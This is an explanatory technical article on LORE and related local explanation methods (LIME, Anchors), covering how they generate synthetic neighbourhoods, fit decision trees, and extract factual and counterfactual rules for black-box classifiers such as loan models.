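# Local rule explanations from decision trees fitted on synthetic neighborhoods: LORE and related methods

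## Explaining one decision with a simple local model

LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) is a method for explaining a single decision of a classifier whose workings are hidden or too complicated to read. It generates artificial inputs that resemble the case, runs the classifier on them, and fits a small decision tree to the results. It then extracts from the tree one rule that accounts for the decision and a set of rules describing the smallest changes that would reverse it. Six computer scientists in Pisa proposed LORE in 2018 for tabular data. It belongs to a family of techniques that explain a complicated model one case at a time by describing the model's behavior around that case in simple terms. LIME and Anchors, the related methods its inventors compared it with most closely, are slightly older.

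### A loan applicant

Suppose a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car applies for a loan, and the lender's software denies it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues use this example in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, the 2019 journal version of the LORE paper.

The software is a classifier, a function that takes a record and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here "deny" or "grant". The applicant's record is the instance, the single input whose classification needs explaining. A classifier is a black box if people can query it, by submitting records and reading the classes it returns, but its internals are unknown or unreadable. Even the lender's own neural network can be a black box, because the lender may have every parameter and still be unable to follow how the network arrived at this denial.

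A local explanation covers only this one decision, while a global explanation describes how the software treats all applicants. LORE, LIME and Anchors all give local explanations. They are also model-agnostic, meaning they use only the inputs and outputs of the black box, so the same procedure works on a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) or a hand-written program. LIME and LORE fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box. A local surrogate has to imitate it only for records like the applicant's. The surrogate's fidelity is how often it agrees with the black box on a stated set of inputs.

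A counterfactual describes a change to the instance that would lead to a different decision. For example, the software would have granted the loan if the clerk's income had been above 900. This is a claim about the software, and querying the classifier cannot show whether a raise would make the clerk more likely to repay.

### Why a decision tree is a set of if-then rules

A decision tree classifies a record by putting it through a series of tests, usually on one feature each. In the tree that Guidotti and colleagues draw for the clerk's case, the test at the top (the root) is whether the applicant is 25 or younger. If so, the next test concerns the job. A clerk then faces a test of income against 900, and an employer a second test of age, against 17. For applicants over 25 the tree tests income against 1500 and, at or below that level, whether they own a car. Every series of tests ends in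 a leaf, which carries a class. The tree has seven leaves:

| Conditions on the way from root to leaf | Class |
|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 | deny |
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | grant |
| age ≤ 17, job = employer | deny |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = employer | grant |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = no | deny |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = yes | grant |
| age > 25, income > 1500 | grant |

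A record reaches a leaf exactly when it meets every condition on the path there. Joining those conditions with "and" and putting the leaf's class after "then" therefore gives a rule that holds for every record the tree classifies. Two tests on the same feature merge into a range, as with the ages between 17 and 25. Since each test sends a record down exactly one branch, every applicant falls under exactly one of the seven rules. The clerk falls under the top one: if age ≤ 25 and job = clerk and income ≤ 900, then deny.

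The rule describes the tree exactly, but it describes the lender's software only as well as the tree imitates that software. A reader cannot tell from the rule alone how good the imitation is.

### LIME and Anchors

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a weighted linear model instead of the tree that LORE fits. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) perturb the instance at random, typically several thousand times, and record the probability f(z) that the black box assigns to the class for each perturbed input z. Each input gets a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the instance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. LIME then looks for the linear function g that minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors, (f(z) − g(z))², using at most K features, where the user chooses K. The explanation lists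 these features and their weights in g. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count toward a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

A list of weights doesn't show where it stops applying. The word "not" may push a model toward a positive verdict in one movie review and have no such effect in the next. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the weights with a short rule, the anchor, under which the black box nearly always returns the same class whatever the other features are. A rule's precision is the share of matching inputs that the black box assigns to the rule's class, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that match it. The search begins with an empty rule, which matches everything, and adds one condition at a time. For each candidate, it draws perturbed inputs that satisfy the conditions and queries the black box, sampling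 more where two candidates are hard to tell apart. It carries the ten most precise candidates into the next round. A rule qualifies once its precision exceeds a threshold, usually 95%, with high statistical confidence. Among qualifying rules, the search picks the one with the largest coverage. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor had a single condition, a FICO credit score of 649 or less, under which the model predicts a bad loan.

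Allowing a few exceptions keeps such rules short. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary approved applicant. A rule with no exceptions might need six conditions, including citizenship and length of employment. With a rule that has only two conditions, on income and debt-to-income ratio, perhaps only 2% of matching applicants would get a different decision.

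### The locality assumption

Each applicant can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the surface where the black box switches from one class to the other, and for a neural network or a large forest it may fold back and forth across the space. LIME, Anchors and LORE all assume that the boundary is simple near any one point, so that a line or a handful of conditions can follow it there. In the original LORE paper, *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) write that near an instance there is "a high chance" that the boundary is clear and simple. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. A general proof is hardly possible, because whether the claim holds depends on the particular classifier. The assumption is in some tension with being model-agnostic, since the three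 methods assume nothing about how the black box works inside but do assume something substantial about the shape of the function it computes.

The assumption can fail if the boundary stays intricate however close one looks. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in the LIME paper that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance. A tree can fit a more complex boundary than a line can, since it can separate several boxes, but a tree small enough to read has only a few. Anchors have a related difficulty with instances right at the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom an income classifier places above $50,000 with a probability of 0.57. Almost any change to his record flips the prediction, and the anchor needs conditions on nine of his twelve features. The anchor is precise, but it applies to hardly anyone else and explains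 little beyond the fact that the case was close.

A surrogate may also miss the boundary near the instance even when that boundary is simple. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed this for LIME on a dataset of 1,000 points with two features, whose two classes form interlocking half-moons. They trained a random forest on the data and drew the lines that LIME fitted for three instances far apart. The forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each instance, but the three lines had similar slopes, close to the overall trend of the data. This happens because, for tabular data, LIME samples inputs from a distribution centered on the whole dataset, not on the instance, and relies on the weights to make the fit local. Features that matter everywhere then mask features that matter only near the instance.

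To measure local accuracy, Laugel and colleagues tested each surrogate on fresh points in a small ball around its instance, with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest data point. On a credit dataset LIME scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement with the black box. Narrowing the kernel raised this only to 0.70, and on a tennis dataset it slightly lowered the score. Sampling around the nearest point of the opposite class raised the credit score to 0.85. This is good evidence that a poorly chosen neighborhood can make an explanation inaccurate even where a linear surrogate would have been adequate. LORE addresses the same problem with a genetic algorithm that searches for inputs of both classes close to the instance.

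Even a careful sampler needs a definition of "close", which the data do not supply. Someone has to decide, for example, how many years' difference in age counts as much as the difference between owning a car and not owning one. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) treats "local" as a loose term that can refer to geometric distance, similarity of meaning or any measure the user chooses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the choice of perturbed inputs among the assumptions researchers should report with feature weights, because it determines which neighborhood the weights describe. Defining closeness gets harder as the number of features grows. *Regional Explanations* (2026) identifies the tuning of LIME's kernel width in high dimensions as a source of unstable results.

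A more radical objection comes from learning theory. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation lets its recipient conclude about the black box. They begin with all the functions the black box might be, given its decision on the instance, and keep only those for which the explanation would also be correct. An explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, where a set is more complex the better its functions can fit random labels. By this standard, an anchor with a precision below 100% is uninformative if the black box could be a decision tree of any depth, roughly because such a tree can use tiny leaves to give any finite set of points any labels without changing the anchor's precision. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the black box could be any differentiable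 function. Both become informative when the black box is known to be simple enough, which means a tree of limited depth for anchors and a function that cannot change faster than a fixed rate for counterfactuals.

LORE's main rule, like an anchor, marks out a box around the instance in which most inputs should get the same class, though Günther and colleagues did not analyze LORE. Their theorem establishes that the locality assumption cannot be dropped. Without some assurance that the black box behaves simply, a rule about one applicant supports no firm conclusion about another. The theorem does not imply that the classifiers lenders actually use are as erratic as the worst case allows.

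### What LORE was meant to add

Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale, Salvatore Ruggieri, Dino Pedreschi, Franco Turini and Fosca Giannotti posted LORE as a preprint in 2018 and published it in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2019. They worked at the University of Pisa and ISTI-CNR, an institute of the Italian research council in the same city. Their stated motive was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as entitling people to "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in automated decisions.

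Guidotti and colleagues mainly wanted counterfactuals. From LIME's weights, a user can guess which features to alter but not by how much, and an anchor describes only the conditions under which the decision stays the same. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had already proposed a way to compute a single altered input that gets a different class. Guidotti and colleagues wanted rules, which describe a whole group of such inputs, and they knew of no earlier model-agnostic method that offered both a rule for the decision and counterfactual rules. They also objected to LIME's random sampling because it ignores which classes the black box returns near the instance. And they wanted to free the user from choosing a number of features, as LIME requires, or a level of precision, as Anchors does. They called LORE parameter-free, although it has several settings with fixed defaults,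 including the number of artificial inputs. Because the user sets no level of precision, LORE's rule doesn't have to reach a minimum, whereas an anchor does.

The journal version sets the three kinds of output side by side for one person in a German credit dataset, whom the black box puts in class 0:

| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
| LORE | Class 0 because credit amount > 836, other debtors = none, credit history = critical account. Class 1 if the amount were ≤ 836, or if the credit history were "all paid back". |
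| LIME | For class 0: duration ≤ 12 months (0.11), single male (0.07), critical account (0.06). For class 1: checking account below 200 marks (0.09), installment category 1 (0.07). |
| Anchors | Class 0 if credit history = critical account and duration ≤ 18 months. |

Only LORE's explanation includes a threshold to cross. Credit history is the one feature that all three explanations share. Loan duration is first on LIME's list and also appears in the anchor, but not in LORE's rules, while credit amount appears only in LORE's. The explanations do not strictly contradict one another, because LIME gives weights, the anchor is a sufficient condition, and LORE's rule is a path in a tree. Still, a reader who saw only one of them would get a different idea of what drove the decision than a reader who saw another, and neither could tell from the explanations alone which idea is closest to the truth.

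A counterfactual can also be useful without being advice. Guidotti and colleagues give an example from a classifier trained on records of criminal defendants, where the prediction of high risk depends on the defendant being African-American and would change if the defendant were white. The defendant cannot act on this, but a judge might learn from it that the software is biased.

LORE also assumes that the user can query the black box as many times as necessary. With the default settings, a single explanation takes thousands of queries. This is reasonable in the settings the paper considers, such as a court case or a company testing its own product. The clerk, who can only submit one application and wait for the answer, could not run LORE without the lender's help.

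## Generating the neighborhood and fitting the tree

LORE fits its tree to a neighborhood of artificial records. It can't rely on the classifier's training data because the user may not have it, and a hand-written program has none. In the 2018 paper, Guidotti and colleagues therefore generate the records with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modeled on natural selection. The algorithm must be given the values each feature can take and how common those values are. In their experiments, they estimated this from the test set, which consisted of the people whose decisions they were going to explain.

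### Evolving the neighbors

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, and builds the next generation from those that score best. In LORE a candidate is a complete record, such as a loan application. The 2018 version goes through these steps:

1. Start with 500 identical copies of the instance.
2. Select the records with the highest fitness as parents.
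3. Cross over about half of them. Crossover takes two parents, picks two features at random, and swaps the parents' values for those features.
4. Mutate about a fifth of the records by giving some of their features new values. Each new value comes at random from that feature's empirical distribution, so a job that 60% of the known applicants hold comes up 60% of the time.
5. Query the black box about the resulting records, score them, and return to step 2. Stop after 10 generations.

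At first all the records are identical, so swapping values between them through crossover changes nothing, and mutation has to create the first differences. Crossover can then combine a record with a higher income and a record with a car into one that has both.

LORE runs the procedure twice, once favoring records that get the same decision as the instance and once favoring records that get a different one. Each run returns 500 records, and LORE merges them into a neighborhood of 1,000. It includes the second run because an applicant may be far from the decision boundary, where almost all random neighbors would get the same decision. A tree fitted to 950 denials and 50 grants can be right 95% of the time with a single leaf that always predicts "deny", but that tree would contain no counterfactual rule.

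Computing a record's fitness requires the black box's decision on that record. Two runs of 500 records over 10 generations therefore take 2 × 500 × 10 = 10,000 queries, not counting the initial copies, whose decision is already known. The German credit dataset on which Guidotti and colleagues tuned the method has 1,000 records, so explaining one of them takes ten times as many queries as the dataset has records. Caching the decisions on records that underwent neither crossover nor mutation reduces the number of queries. At the default rates, these records make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of each generation, so about 6,000 queries would remain.

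### Scoring a neighbor

Write x for the instance, z for a candidate, b for the black box and d(x, z) for the distance between the two records, which runs from 0 to 1. The fitness functions of the 2018 version, for the same-class run and the other-class run, are:

fitness₌(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

fitness≠(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

The symbol I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A candidate gets one point for having the right class and up to one more for being close to the instance. The last term subtracts a point from exact copies of the instance, which would otherwise score highest in the same-class run without contributing anything.

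The distance has to combine categorical features, such as job, with continuous ones, such as income. For m features, of which h are categorical, it is

d(x, z) = (h/m) · SimpleMatch(x, z) + ((m − h)/m) · NormEuclid(x, z)

NormEuclid is a Euclidean distance over the continuous features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The categorical part of the distance only makes sense as the share of features on which two records disagree, although Guidotti and colleagues call it the "simple matching coefficient", which usually means the share on which they agree. With the usual meaning, the formula would put identical records far apart and the search would move away from the instance.

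Under this formula, every categorical mismatch adds 1/m to the distance. For a record with four features, getting a car adds 0.25, and so does changing from clerk to any other job. LORE's measure of closeness is a convention that does not account for how hard it is to change jobs or buy a car.

The clerk from the loan example (age 22, income 800, no car) has two categorical and two continuous features, so each part of the distance has a weight of one half. Suppose that the lender's software decides as the example tree does, and that raising the income to 950 gives a NormEuclid of 0.10. Three candidates, and the clerk's own record, then score as follows:

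| Candidate | Decision | Distance | Same-class fitness | Other-class fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 950 | grant | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Owns a car | deny | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Employer who owns a car | grant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| The clerk's own record | deny | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the other-class run, the employer with a car scores higher than the clerk with a car despite being twice as far away. Any record that changes the decision scores at least 1, and all others score below 1 however close they are, so distance only affects the order within each group.

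### Class probabilities in place of labels

LORE_sa, the "stable and actionable" successor to LORE, fits several trees on separate neighborhoods and merges them. It also has a different fitness function. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, replaced the yes-or-no test on the class with a comparison of the probabilities that the black box assigns to each class:

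fitness₌(z) = d(x, z) + l(p(x), p(z))

fitness≠(z) = d(x, z) + 1 − l(p(x), p(z))

Lower scores are now better, and the instance itself gets an infinite score, which excludes it. The vector p(x) lists the class probabilities for x. The function l is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The change lets the population move toward the boundary even while the software still denies everyone in it. For example, two applicants might be equally far from the clerk but have denial probabilities of 95% and 55%. The 2018 function scores them the same, while the later one scores the second applicant higher in the other-class run.

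The disadvantage is that a candidate that changes the class can now lose to one that doesn't. Suppose the black box gives the instance probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), and a candidate at distance 0.4 gets (0.4, 0.6), which changes the decision. The cosine between the two vectors is (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.906 × 0.721), or about 0.64, so the candidate scores 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.04 in the other-class run. A near copy of the instance, at distance 0.01 and with the same probabilities, scores 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. Lower is better here, so the near copy wins, even though the run is meant to find candidates that change the class. Under the 2018 function, where higher is better, the class-changing candidate would have won by 1.60 to 0.99.

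With those probabilities, a class-changing candidate has to be within a distance of about 0.37 of the instance to outrank the near copy. The limit is much stricter for borderline cases. If the instance has probabilities of (0.55, 0.45) and a candidate has (0.45, 0.55), the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.98, and the candidate must be within 0.03. In the German credit data, which have 20 features, changing a single categorical feature adds 0.05 to the distance, which already exceeds that limit. Candidates that the black box assigns to the other class with more confidence can still outrank the near copy, but they may be harder to find near the instance.

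Merging the results of the two runs guarantees two halves of equal size. Guidotti and colleagues write that it guarantees a balanced neighborhood, but the records in the second half belong to another class only if the search finds such records, which is less certain with the later fitness function than with the earlier one. For a black box that returns only labels, l becomes 0 for the same class and 1 for a different one, and class-changing records again rank first.

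### Where the points gather

Both runs rank records of the required class above all others, then favor those closest to the instance. The same-class records therefore cluster around the instance, while the other-class records cluster just across the decision boundary, where it passes nearest to the instance. The clerk's neighborhood would contain denied applications with incomes around 800 and granted ones with incomes slightly above 900.

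In both papers, Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the effect with a random forest on two features. The genetic neighborhood is denser near the decision boundary than a set of points scattered uniformly around the same instance. They compare this to Laugel and colleagues' proposal to move the center of the sampling toward the boundary. The comparison fits the other-class half of the neighborhood better than the same-class half, which stays centered on the instance.

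The gap between the two halves limits how exact the tree's thresholds can be. If the highest denied income in the neighborhood is 840 and the lowest granted one is 905, every threshold in between separates the records perfectly, so the tree cannot locate the software's actual switch at 900.

Neither fitness function rewards variety. A record does not score higher for differing from the other 499, so if one route across the boundary is shorter than the rest, selection keeps favoring it. In the clerk's case, a higher income is a shorter route than a different job. Given enough generations, selection would remove most applicants with a different job, and the tree would have little evidence that changing jobs also leads to a grant. Mutation counteracts this by reintroducing other values, and stopping after 10 generations limits it.

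### Impossible records

Mutation draws a new value for each feature without regard to the others, so it can produce a 17-year-old with a doctorate. In the LORE_sa paper, Guidotti and colleagues state that they treat the features as independent and do not estimate how they vary together. For continuous features, LORE_sa also replaces the raw frequencies with whichever of ten standard distributions fits them best, such as the normal, the exponential or the log-normal. It can therefore produce individual values that never occur in the data, as well as odd combinations of values.

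Selection does not remove implausible records, because neither fitness function has a term for plausibility. The black box still returns a decision for a 17-year-old with a doctorate, but if it was trained on real applicants, its training data probably included no one similar, and the decision may be close to arbitrary. Tree fitting gives this decision the same weight as all the others and may produce a branch that no real applicant could reach. The preference for close neighbors helps somewhat, because a record that differs from a real person in one feature is less likely to be implausible than one that differs in five. Guidotti and colleagues leave the problem to future work and suggest building known dependencies, such as the one between age and education, into neighbor generation or tree fitting.

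### Fitting the tree

Once the neighborhood is complete, the 2018 version of LORE fits a decision tree to it using yadt, an implementation of the standard C4.5 algorithm. C4.5 starts with all the records at the root and looks for the test that best separates the classes. It measures how mixed a set of records is by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of records in class i. A neighborhood with 500 denials and 500 grants has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. A test that puts all the denials on one side and all the grants on the other reduces this to zero. C4.5 then repeats the search within each branch. It also corrects for the advantage that tests with many branches would otherwise have, which matters here because yadt gives a categorical feature one branch for each of its values.

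LORE_sa instead uses CART, which splits records into two groups at a time. For LORE, the difference is mostly in how the rules are worded. A rule from CART may contain a condition such as "job is not clerk", where a rule from yadt would specify a particular job.

The 2018 algorithm does not ensure that the tree assigns the instance itself the same class as the black box. On the German credit data, the two differed in about 3% of cases, and the factual rule then explains a decision that the black box did not make. LORE_sa starts over if the merged tree disagrees with the black box on the instance, which Guidotti and colleagues report happened in 0.4% of cases.

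### Tests of the settings

Guidotti and colleagues chose the default settings by experiment in 2018. They varied the number of generations and the size of the neighborhood on the German credit data, and report similar results on their other two datasets. With 1,000 records, the fitness settled near its best value after 10 generations. By then the surrogate's fidelity was almost at its maximum, and the trees and rules had become small and stopped changing much. The size of the neighborhood made little difference to fidelity but did affect how often the tree classified the instance correctly. They chose 1,000 records as a compromise between this accuracy and running time. Fidelity here means agreement on the same artificial records that trained the tree, so it is a weak guide for choosing settings. A tree can fit its training records well even if they are in the wrong place.

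For LORE_sa, Guidotti and colleagues varied four settings one at a time on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants:

| Setting | 2018 default | LORE_sa default | Effect in the LORE_sa tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records per run | 500 | 500 | Above 1,000, little gain in fitness and much longer rules |
| Generations | 10 | 20 | Poor results if very low, stable above 10 |
| Crossover probability | 0.5 | 0.7 | Affects only the length of the rules |
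| Mutation probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | Higher values give shorter rules with lower coverage |

The test of the number of generations confirms the choice made in 2018. The mutation setting involves a trade-off between short rules and widely applicable ones, and a user would normally want both. With higher mutation, distance from the instance also separated the two classes in the neighborhood less clearly. These results come from one dataset, and varying one setting at a time cannot show whether, for example, a high mutation rate needs more generations.

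The choice of distance function turned out to matter more than the first test suggested. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues compared the normalized Euclidean distance with two alternatives on the German data and saw no considerable difference. Fidelity was 0.967 with the Euclidean distance and 0.976 with the cosine distance, for example, and the average rule had about two conditions either way. They suggested that the tree smooths over the differences, because it turns individual records into general patterns. The LORE_sa paper repeated the comparison with more measures on three datasets, and on a credit dataset from FICO the averages were:

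| Distance function | Fidelity | Separation | Coverage | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized Euclidean | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Normalized mean deviation | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Separation is positive if the other-class records are farther from the instance than the same-class ones, and its maximum is 1. Coverage is the share of the neighborhood that matches the factual rule. Instability measures how much the explanations differ between an instance and the real records most similar to it, relative to how different the records are. Fidelity is identical in all three rows, while coverage varies by a factor of two and instability by a factor of almost four, although the exact instability ratio means little because the scores vary widely from case to case. The distance function therefore matters on this dataset, but a user who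 checked only fidelity would miss its effect. The Euclidean distance came first or close to first on most measures, which supports keeping it as the default.

### The software package

KDD Lab, the inventors' research group in Pisa, maintains a Python package called LORE_sa, whose version 1.1.3 dates from June 2026. Its PyPI project page, *LOcal Rule-based Explanation*, describes a process that generates one neighborhood and trains one decision tree on it. Despite the package's name, this process is closer to the 2018 method than to that method's successor.

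The genetic generator in the package differs from both papers in several details. According to KDD Lab's *Source code for lore_sa.neighgen.genetic*, it runs for 30 generations by default, with the crossover and mutation probabilities from the 2018 paper. It selects parents by tournament, repeatedly drawing three records at random and keeping the fittest until the next generation is full. Its fitness function compares class labels, not probabilities. It applies the same S-shaped curve to closeness and class agreement, then averages the results. A record that changes the class still outranks one that doesn't. The program queries the black box only about records that have gone through crossover or mutation, about 60% of each generation, so a neighborhood of 1,000 records takes around 18,000 queries instead of 30,000.

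The current version of the generator does not penalize exact copies of the instance, a change that may have been unintentional. The 2018 formula penalizes them, and an older version of the generator, still in the same file, gives them no credit for closeness in the same-class run. In the current version, an exact copy gets the highest possible score. Because the population starts out as nothing but copies, selection tends to preserve them, and much of the same-class half may consist of the instance repeated many times. The code reduces this repetition somewhat, because the last round of mutation comes after the last selection, so its new records remain in the population, and because the program also adds some of the best distinct records it has found.

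Users can replace the genetic search with the random generator in KDD Lab's *Source code for lore_sa.neighgen.random*. It randomly changes the instance, with a default mutation probability of 0.1, and then balances the classes. Because it doesn't score successive generations, it needs far fewer queries. A third option, a probabilistic variant of the genetic algorithm, is meant as a compromise between speed and quality. KDD Lab's *Get Started* recommends the genetic version for most purposes and the random one for quick exploration of simple datasets. This agrees with the inventors' tests, in which genetic neighborhoods mostly scored better. The guide also advises generating more records if fidelity falls below 0.7.

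## Reading the factual rule and the counterfactual rules from the tree

LORE extracts the explanation from the fitted tree by comparing its paths. The procedure is nearly the same in the 2018 version, which uses a single tree, and in LORE_sa, which uses a tree that merges several. Only LORE_sa queries the black box again, to check each altered record before suggesting it.

### Rules as sets of conditions

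A split condition restricts one feature to a range. Guidotti and colleagues write it as a ∈ [v₁, v₂], where either bound may be infinite. "Income ≤ 900" becomes income ∈ [−∞, 900], and "car = no" becomes a range with a single value. A rule p → y assigns class y to the records that meet every split condition in its premise p. The rule is consistent with the tree if the tree also assigns y to all of those records. Every path from the root to a leaf gives a consistent rule.

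The factual rule comes from the path that the instance follows. A counterfactual rule has another class and a premise p[δ], which is p after an update δ. The update is itself a set of conditions, and it overwrites whatever p contains about the same features:

{age ≤ 25, sex = male}[age > 25] = {age > 25, sex = male}

Here the condition on age changes and the condition on sex stays the same. The notation represents a counterfactual as the reasons for the actual decision with some of them changed. In practice LORE never computes δ, because every path to another class already provides the premise of a consistent counterfactual rule. If the path has no condition on a feature that appears in p, δ gives that feature an unlimited range.

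To choose among these paths, LORE counts the conditions that the instance x fails. For a path with the set of conditions q, the count is

nf(q, x) = |{sc ∈ q : x does not meet sc}|

where sc stands for a split condition. LORE keeps the path with the lowest count, or all of them if several tie.

### The loan tree, path by path

In the LORE_sa paper, Guidotti and colleagues work through the extraction on a variant of the loan tree that tests sex instead of job. The applicant is a 22-year-old man with an income of 800 and no car. Among people aged 25 or younger, the tree grants loans to men with an income above 900 and to women older than 17. Anyone over 25 needs an income above 1500 or a car to get a loan.

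The man's path gives the factual rule: if age ≤ 25 and sex = male and income ≤ 900, then deny. Four paths lead to "grant":

| Conditions on the path | Conditions he fails | nf |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, sex = male, income > 900 | income | 1 |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, sex = female | sex | 1 |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = yes | age, car | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE checks each path and tracks the lowest count of unmet conditions so far. The income path sets it to 1, the sex path ties with it, and LORE discards the other two. The explanation therefore contains two counterfactual rules. The tree would grant the loan if the applicant's income were above 900, or if he were a woman, though he can't act on the second rule.

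### Changes the applicant cannot make

The 2018 version has no way to exclude such rules. Guidotti and colleagues observed in a footnote that, for a 26-year-old, "age ≤ 25" looks closer than "age > 30", although nobody can become younger. LORE_sa lets the user supply a set of constraints U. Each constraint can fix a feature at its current value, prevent it from increasing, or prevent it from decreasing. Setting U = {sex = male} excludes the path that requires a change of sex and leaves only the income path.

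Formally, a path q passes if its conditions imply every constraint in U on the features that appear in q. The income path contains "sex = male", which implies the constraint, while "sex = female" contradicts it. For numerical features, though, the test as written is too strict. Suppose the only constraint is that the man cannot get younger, so U = {age ≥ 22}. The income path contains "age ≤ 25", which does not imply "age ≥ 22" because it also admits a 19-year-old. The test therefore rejects the path, even though the man could follow it without changing his age. It accepts both paths for people over 25, since everyone over 25 is over 22. The man would learn that he could get a loan in a few years with a car or a much higher income, but not that a small raise would be enough now.

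Checking only the conditions that the instance fails avoids the problem. KDD Lab's *lore sa.surrogate.DecisionTreeSurrogate* documents such a check in the Python package, which tests whether a failed condition involves a feature on a forbidden list. The income path passes because the man would have to change only his income.

LORE_sa applies the constraints before it compares the counts, so it can select a path with more failed conditions when the constraints rule out those with fewer. If the man can change neither his sex nor his income, the best remaining option under the looser check is to wait until he is over 25 and get a car. When Guidotti and colleagues fixed features such as age, race and sex on four datasets, LORE_sa returned fewer counterfactual rules, and these required more changes on average.

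The counterfactual rules can only be as sensible as the constraints someone thinks to set. In one example from Guidotti and colleagues, a neural network rates a 20-year-old African-American defendant as high risk. Without constraints, several of the rules require a different age, sex or race. After fixing those features, they obtain rules that require fewer prior arrests or more days between the screening and the arrest. They call these rules actionable, but the defendant cannot undo an arrest or change its date. A constraint that the number of prior arrests cannot fall would have removed the first kind of rule.

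### From a rule to an altered application

A counterfactual rule describes a set of records, and LORE also picks out one of them. For each condition that the instance fails, it moves the feature to the nearest value that meets the condition, and it leaves all other features alone. The income path turns the man's record into

x′ = {age = 22, sex = male, income = 900 + ε, car = no}

where ε is a small positive amount, needed because the condition is "above 900". This is the counterfactual instance. LORE_sa then queries the black box about x′ and withholds it if the black box still denies the loan, which does happen. In one implementation, *Source code for lore_explainer.rule*, this query is optional and depends on whether the caller passes in the black box's prediction function.

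The check applies to a single record at the edge of the rule's region, where a small error in the tree's threshold matters most. If the lender's software switches at 930, it will deny the loan at 901 and grant it at 1,000. The counterfactual instance then fails the check, although the rule is right about most incomes it covers. An instance can also pass the check because the software grants the loan at 901, even though it denies the loan elsewhere in the region. The published algorithm doesn't remove a rule whose counterfactual instance fails, so a user may still see the rule without the instance.

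### What the count leaves out

The term "minimal" is accurate with respect to the tree. Suppose changing two features of a record is enough to reverse the tree's decision. The changed record follows a path to the new class, and the original record can fail that path's conditions only on those two features. If each feature has one condition on the path, the original record fails at most two conditions. The lowest number of failed conditions over all paths to a different class therefore equals the smallest number of features that have to change.

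A path may test the same feature more than once, for example income against 900 and later against 1500, so KDD Lab includes a function that merges these tests into one condition per feature. Conditions on a categorical feature can also need merging. A clerk fails both "job is not clerk" and "job is employer", although a single change of job would satisfy both. Unless the program merges these conditions too, the count of failed conditions is too high by one.

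The count of failed conditions does not reflect how large or difficult a change is. The man fails one condition whether he needs an income of 801 or 100,800. In the loan tree, a raise of just over 100 counts the same as a change of sex. Extreme thresholds are less likely because the tree can only place thresholds within the neighborhood, but once the tree is complete, distance does not affect the choice between paths.

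Keeping only the lowest count can also hide the most practical option. An applicant might be able to get the loan either by asking for slightly less money and repaying it slightly sooner, or by being ten years older. The applicant fails two conditions on the first path and one on the second, so LORE returns the second and discards the first. A constraint on age would fix this case, but it wouldn't help if the single change were very hard rather than impossible, such as doubling one's income. Guidotti and colleagues note that relaxing the minimal-count requirement would produce more counterfactual rules, though these would require more changes.

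### Conditions that do no work

A path can also contain conditions that make no difference to the decision. In the loan tree, the path "age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = yes" leads to a loan, but anyone over 25 with an income above 1500 gets one too. The tree therefore grants the loan to every car owner over 25, and the income condition is redundant. It is in the path only because the tree tests income before car ownership.

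This is misleading when the path serves as a factual rule. A 30-year-old with a car and an income of 1,200 would read that the loan was granted because of age, the car and an income of *at most* 1,500, as if a low income had helped. A condition is unnecessary if, after it is deleted, no path to another class is compatible with the remaining conditions. Deleting the income condition leaves "age > 25, car = yes", which is incompatible with all three paths to "deny" because two require an age of 25 or less and the third requires having no car.

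Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that redundant conditions are a general problem in decision trees. They prove that for some functions even the smallest possible tree has paths with arbitrarily many more conditions than the decision requires. They also found redundant conditions in almost all the cases they examined, including textbook examples and trees that other researchers had optimized for size. Their algorithms remove the redundancy in polynomial time, and the running time is negligible in practice.

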